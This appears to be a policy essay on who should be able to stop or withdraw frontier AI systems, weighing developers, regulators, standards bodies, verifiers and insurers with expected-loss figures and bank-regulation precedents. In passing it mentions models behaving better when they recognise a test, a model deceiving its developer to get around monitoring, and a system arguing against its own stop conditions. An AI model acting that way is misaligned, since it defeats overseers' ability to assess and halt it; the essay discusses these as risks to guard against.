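Letting either body stop a system is clearly best on these figures, even though it stops the most safe systems. But if a dangerous system caused harm of 90 instead of 990, requiring both to agree would be best, with a loss of 680 against 1,616. Letting either body stop a system becomes the best rule once a dangerous system would cause more than about 31 times the harm of a wrongful stop. People who disagree about who should hold the authority may therefore disagree mainly about how bad a disaster would be.

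A company can normally withdraw its own product whenever it likes, so if a regulator can also order a withdrawal, either one can stop the system. A law that required both to agree would have to forbid the company from withdrawing a model by itself, which would be strange. A more realistic version would require two public bodies, such as an agency and a court, to agree before the government could stop a system.

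### When both miss the same systems

Assuming independent errors likely overstates the benefit of having two bodies. The share of dangerous systems that at least one body catches equals the developer's share plus the regulator's share, minus the share that both catch. With independent errors, that is 50% + 60% − 30% = 80%. The second body adds less as the share that both catch grows.

Suppose the developer and the regulator rely on the same tests, and a quarter of dangerous systems pass all of them, so neither body stops those. To keep their overall rates at 50% and 60%, the developer must stop two-thirds of the dangerous systems that fail a test, and the regulator must stop four-fifths. Together they catch 14 out of 15 of these, or 70% of all dangerous systems. The middle row below also assumes that only a fifth of safe systems ever look alarming. In the last row, the regulator catches everything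 the developer catches, so the developer's power to stop the system adds nothing.

| Overlap between the two bodies | Either may stop: dangerous systems caught | Either may stop: safe systems stopped | Both must agree: dangerous systems caught | Both must agree: safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 14.5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Some shared evidence | 70% | 12.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
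| Complete overlap | 60% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Shared pressures reduce the benefit of a second body, just as shared evidence does. Both bodies are likely to be slow to act on harm that nobody can trace, and both will hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people love, so a second body probably helps least with gradual harms. A regulator that runs its own tests and looks for different faults would add more, and the two bodies could then catch over 80% between them.

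Each body may also be less vigilant because the other can act. If this lowered the developer's chance of stopping a dangerous system from 50% to 30%, and the regulator's from 60% to 40%, together they would stop 58% of dangerous systems, slightly fewer than the 60% the regulator would have stopped alone. A law can reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to decide within a fixed time of receiving a serious warning, whatever the developer does.

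### Remedies for particular causes

If permission to run a system expires unless someone renews it, status-quo bias no longer favours leaving the system on. Officials must also sign each renewal, which makes them easier to blame for later harm. In the earlier illustration, a regulator faced protests over any stop and had a 20% chance of being blamed for harm, so it shut a system down only when the chance of danger was above 53%. If signing a renewal raised the chance of blame to 50%, that threshold would fall to 22%.

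Renewals can become routine, though, and an agency that approves every one on the last day gains little from them. A permission that expires also requires the regulator to approve the system first, so the regulator has a decision to defend later.

The officials who approved a system should therefore not decide whether to withdraw it. The Californian bank study is some evidence that newcomers admit failures sooner. The FDA's separate safety office, whose staff could mostly only give advice, shows that the second team also needs power. A small AI regulator may not have enough experts for two teams, but it could borrow reviewers from another agency. A company could give the decision to directors who took no part in releasing the system.

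Limits on where officials can work after they leave address the revolving door. Patent examiners also favoured firms near their eventual employer, so a rule covering only the company an official dealt with would probably miss much of the effect. The rule would have to cover every frontier developer, for perhaps two years. It should still allow other jobs in the field, because the SEC's lawyers were tougher when they were heading for firms that valued toughness. Any such limit makes hiring harder for an agency that already struggles to find experts. Paying former officials while they wait would help, and a few dozen salaries would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

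Because blame is lopsided, decisions about stopping a system need better records. After the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the United States had no clear answer on who should decide to stop a model, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public would know it was justified. At every serious decision, each body could record its estimate of the danger, its evidence, and its reasons for stopping or continuing. It could publish the reasons and withhold details that would help an attacker.

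An outside panel could later review a random sample of these decisions. The sample would need to include decisions to leave a system running, because most of those are never made public. Leaver's model suggests that reviewing both mistaken stops and mistaken decisions to leave a system running would make weak regulators less lenient. The panel should judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, or it will count most sensible stops as mistakes. Over several years, the recorded estimates would show roughly how much danger each body had tolerated, which a published count of shutdowns cannot show.

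The usual remedy for persuasion is for officials to set the conditions for stopping before customers depend on the system and before anyone has an argument for making an exception. The company or the system itself can later argue about whether the conditions apply, but it has less room to argue about how much danger is acceptable.

### What fixed rules did for failing banks

American bank regulators have worked under a rule of this kind for over 30 years. In the 1980s, officials let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the rescue cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In December 1991, Congress passed a law that took away some of the officials' discretion.

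The law sorts banks into five levels by their capital, which is roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses. When a bank drops below the second level, it must submit a plan to raise capital, and its regulator must limit its growth. The restrictions tighten as capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to close the bank or take it over. The regulator can take another course only if the federal deposit insurer agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better.

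This law's results in the 2008 financial crisis were disappointing. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

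The main trouble was that a bank's reported capital stays high until the bank admits that its loans are bad, and bankers are slow to admit this. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White examined 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that closing the banks sooner, using a measure that counted bad loans earlier, would have saved the insurance fund as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of its total losses on those banks.

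Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 exposed another weakness of fixed conditions. The bank had lost heavily on bonds, but the rules let it leave those losses out of its main capital figures until it sold the bonds. It was therefore still in the top capital level when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed it the next morning, and the fixed conditions had not required them to do anything before then.

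The law may still have helped despite these failures. A study of failures leaves out banks that survived because they raised new capital to avoid the penalties. Regulators told the Government Accountability Office that the law encouraged banks to do this and made closures more orderly. We also don't know how much longer officials would have waited without a deadline. The evidence suggests only that a fixed rule can force officials to act when a measure reaches a set level, but can't ensure that the measure reaches that level in time.

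### What AI could use instead of capital

AI has no measure as good as bank capital. Accountants measure capital in dollars, under rules that apply to every bank and change slowly. A test score that signals danger this year may mean much less next year, after developers have added safeguards or the test has become too easy. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Even a threshold that sounds precise can leave room for argument, as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of research speed did.

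Events are easier to recognise than scores. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June defines a "critical safety incident" to include:

- theft of a model's weights
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks it covers
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring, in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe

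This list determines what companies must report under the framework, and a legislature could also use it to decide when a system must stop. Deception is the most useful item for that because it can be discovered before anyone is hurt. But the framework would give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is too long for a rule meant to stop a system early.

An automatic shutdown after every such event would sometimes be foolish. For example, turning off a model after a thief has copied its weights would not stop the thief from using the copy. A compromise based on the bank law would stop the system after such an event unless the regulator signs and publishes a reason for letting it run and a second agency agrees. Officials could still be persuaded to make an exception, but they would have to defend it afterwards.

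### Amodei's power to block

In June 2026, shortly before the government forced his company's models offline, Dario Amodei called for a regulator with the legal power to block or reverse a frontier model's release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares these models to aircraft and the proposed regulator to the FAA. The power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The FAA is a mixed precedent, since it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

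Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. They would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review them. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework does not list a halt to training among the remedies.

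Its safeguards against favouritism are strong. One option would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and to ignore anything about a company unrelated to the danger, which addresses hostility to a particular company. In June, this rule would have required officials to explain why they restricted Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5, although they could have replied that GPT-5.5 was less capable.

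Other safeguards could make the government slow to stop any system. Under the framework, the agency might have to go to court for every remedy and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. A stop would then require an evaluator to find the danger, the agency to sue and a judge to agree. If each did so for 80% of the dangerous systems that reached them, the government would stop only 51% of them. The framework does allow temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent, but a court would have to uphold them within a set time.

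Much would then depend on the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking jobs with developers. These are good remedies for the biases described earlier, but they are optional, while hiring an evaluator is one of the framework's main requirements. If a legislature adopted only the requirement, developers would choose their own evaluators.

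The framework also sets a higher bar for withdrawing models already in use, which builds in some reluctance to withdraw them, part of which is justified. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei wants an agency that could block releases from its first day. The framework more tentatively suggests that governments could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

### Hassabis's standards body

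Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the SEC. The AI industry would provide most of the funding, and the body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

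Industry money would let the body pay for good staff and enough computing power, which CAISI lacks. Well-paid experts also have less reason to please a developer in the hope of a job there. But a body that can lose its funding by offending a large member has a strong reason to be lenient. A compulsory levy, set by law and paid regardless of test results, would remove much of that pressure.

Hassabis wants the body eventually to write tests that developers have never seen. The two sides would then miss fewer of the same problems, and a company would find it harder to train its model to pass.

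The proposal is weaker once a model is in use. Developers would work with the body on serious faults found after release, but Hassabis does not describe any power to order a withdrawal. The developer would therefore still decide whether to stop the model, while facing the losses that stopping brings. Testing before release is still very useful because stopping is easiest then.

Hassabis also raises the possibility of the body coordinating a slowdown among all the leading developers. This would reduce competitive pressure, which most other remedies do not address. The developer in the earlier illustration lost 10 from any stop and had a threshold of 9%. If 4 of that 10 came from customers and research time lost to rivals, and the rivals stopped too, its threshold would fall to about 5.5%. The same power could help established companies protect themselves, which is a good reason to put it under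 public supervision.

The companies are going ahead without that supervision for now. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the body would have. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that some people fear it will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights.

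A body run by rival companies might be stricter than each company would be with itself, since every member gains when another's model goes offline. But the members will also have their own models judged by the others later, so they may go easy on one another. Without a public supervisor, outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening.

The government's own arrangement is also voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may give the companies better evidence, but the companies will still decide what to do with it.

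### Private verifiers and insurers

Several legislatures are considering a market in private oversight, in which developers would hire government-licensed independent verification organisations to certify that their systems are safe. Weil (2026) reviews the proposals in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a trial with up to five verifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified companies from some lawsuits failed this year.

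Supporters of private verifiers argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update their standards faster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and the companies they rated could shop for the best rating. A government that revoked the licences of lenient verifiers would need the expertise to check their judgments, and the shortage of that expertise was the reason for using verifiers.

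Verifiers would therefore greatly reduce a regulator's ignorance but do very little to reduce a developer's bias. They might even add a new bias, since a verifier that fails a popular model could lose its largest customer. Protection from lawsuits would make the developer's bias worse, because the developer would lose less by leaving a dangerous system running.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the harm, so it has a reason to assess the system accurately. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Insurers could hire the same experts that verifiers would, and charge more when a system is hard to evaluate.

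Insurance would also work like a permit that expires. Commercial policies usually run for a year, and Weil expects large changes, such as a new frontier training run, to trigger a new assessment. If the law required developers to be insured, a system could keep running only while an insurer was willing to risk its own money on it, which is a better test than an official's approval.

The main weakness is that insurers can go bankrupt too. Suppose an insurer covers the first $50 billion of harm and believes there is a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster within the year. A fair premium for that risk would be $500 million, but the expected harm to the public is $100 billion. Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days in the third quarter, so it would pay the premium and keep the system running.

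Weil concedes this and offers partial answers. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All developers could share the cost of a disaster any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses. If there were 100 near misses for every $10 trillion disaster, damages of $100 billion per near miss would make a developer liable for the full expected harm, in amounts a very large company could pay. But courts would struggle to decide how near each miss had been.

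Competition among insurers could also cause trouble, because a developer will tend to buy from whichever insurer is most optimistic about its system's safety, and that insurer may be wrong. It would eventually lose money on the mistake, but perhaps not for years. So insurance looks most useful for moderate, traceable harms such as cyberattacks, but for a catastrophe, someone still needs the power to stop the system directly.

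### The case against easy stopping

Stopping safe systems causes harm. If the two bodies in the example reviewed every model once a year, and either could stop it, a hospital that relied on a safe model should expect a wrongful stop about every seven years. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, which makes their rules burdensome and ineffective. Making systems easy to stop could also lead developers to share less with the regulator, because any worrying result might take their product offline.

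Short stops avoid some of this harm. Suppose the public loses 1 from a two-week stop instead of 10, and tests during those weeks would reveal 80% of dangerous systems. The stop is worth ordering when the chance of danger is above about 0.13%, compared with 1% for a permanent shutdown. A law could let either body order a short stop on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence for a long one. Keeping an older model on standby would make short stops easier.

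Political abuse is harder to prevent. Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, treated the June order as a problem of arbitrary power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. An official who can take a company's main product offline can also ask for things like a favourable contract or a chatbot that is kinder to the president. The official may never need to issue an order, so a court would have nothing to review.

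Requiring officials to publish every request they make of a developer would expose some of this pressure. Orders to stop a system could also expire after two weeks unless a judge extends them. But an order that expires favours running the system, just as a permission that expires favours stopping it. If the court is slow, a dangerous system restarts without anyone deciding that it should. A judge should therefore be able to extend the stop during the hearing, with a deadline for the final ruling so that the developer doesn't wait for years as Makena's patients and regulators did.

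Stopping a system can also send its customers to a less careful developer. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of being dangerous, its closest rival has a 5% chance, and the harm from each is proportional to how much people use it. On the public's figures, leaving the first system running has an expected loss of 39.6. Stopping it has an expected loss of 9.6 if nobody switches to the rival and 59.1 if everyone does. Stopping therefore lowers the expected loss only if fewer than about 61% of users switch.

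Developers have an incentive to exaggerate this danger, but a regulator can check their claim by testing the rival's model for the same fault. If the rival is no safer, the regulator should stop both, which removes most of the argument for leaving the first one running. This works only if the regulator can stop the rival. When the likely replacement is a foreign system, or one whose weights are already public, some of the danger will remain whatever the regulator decides, so the threshold for stopping the domestic system should be higher.
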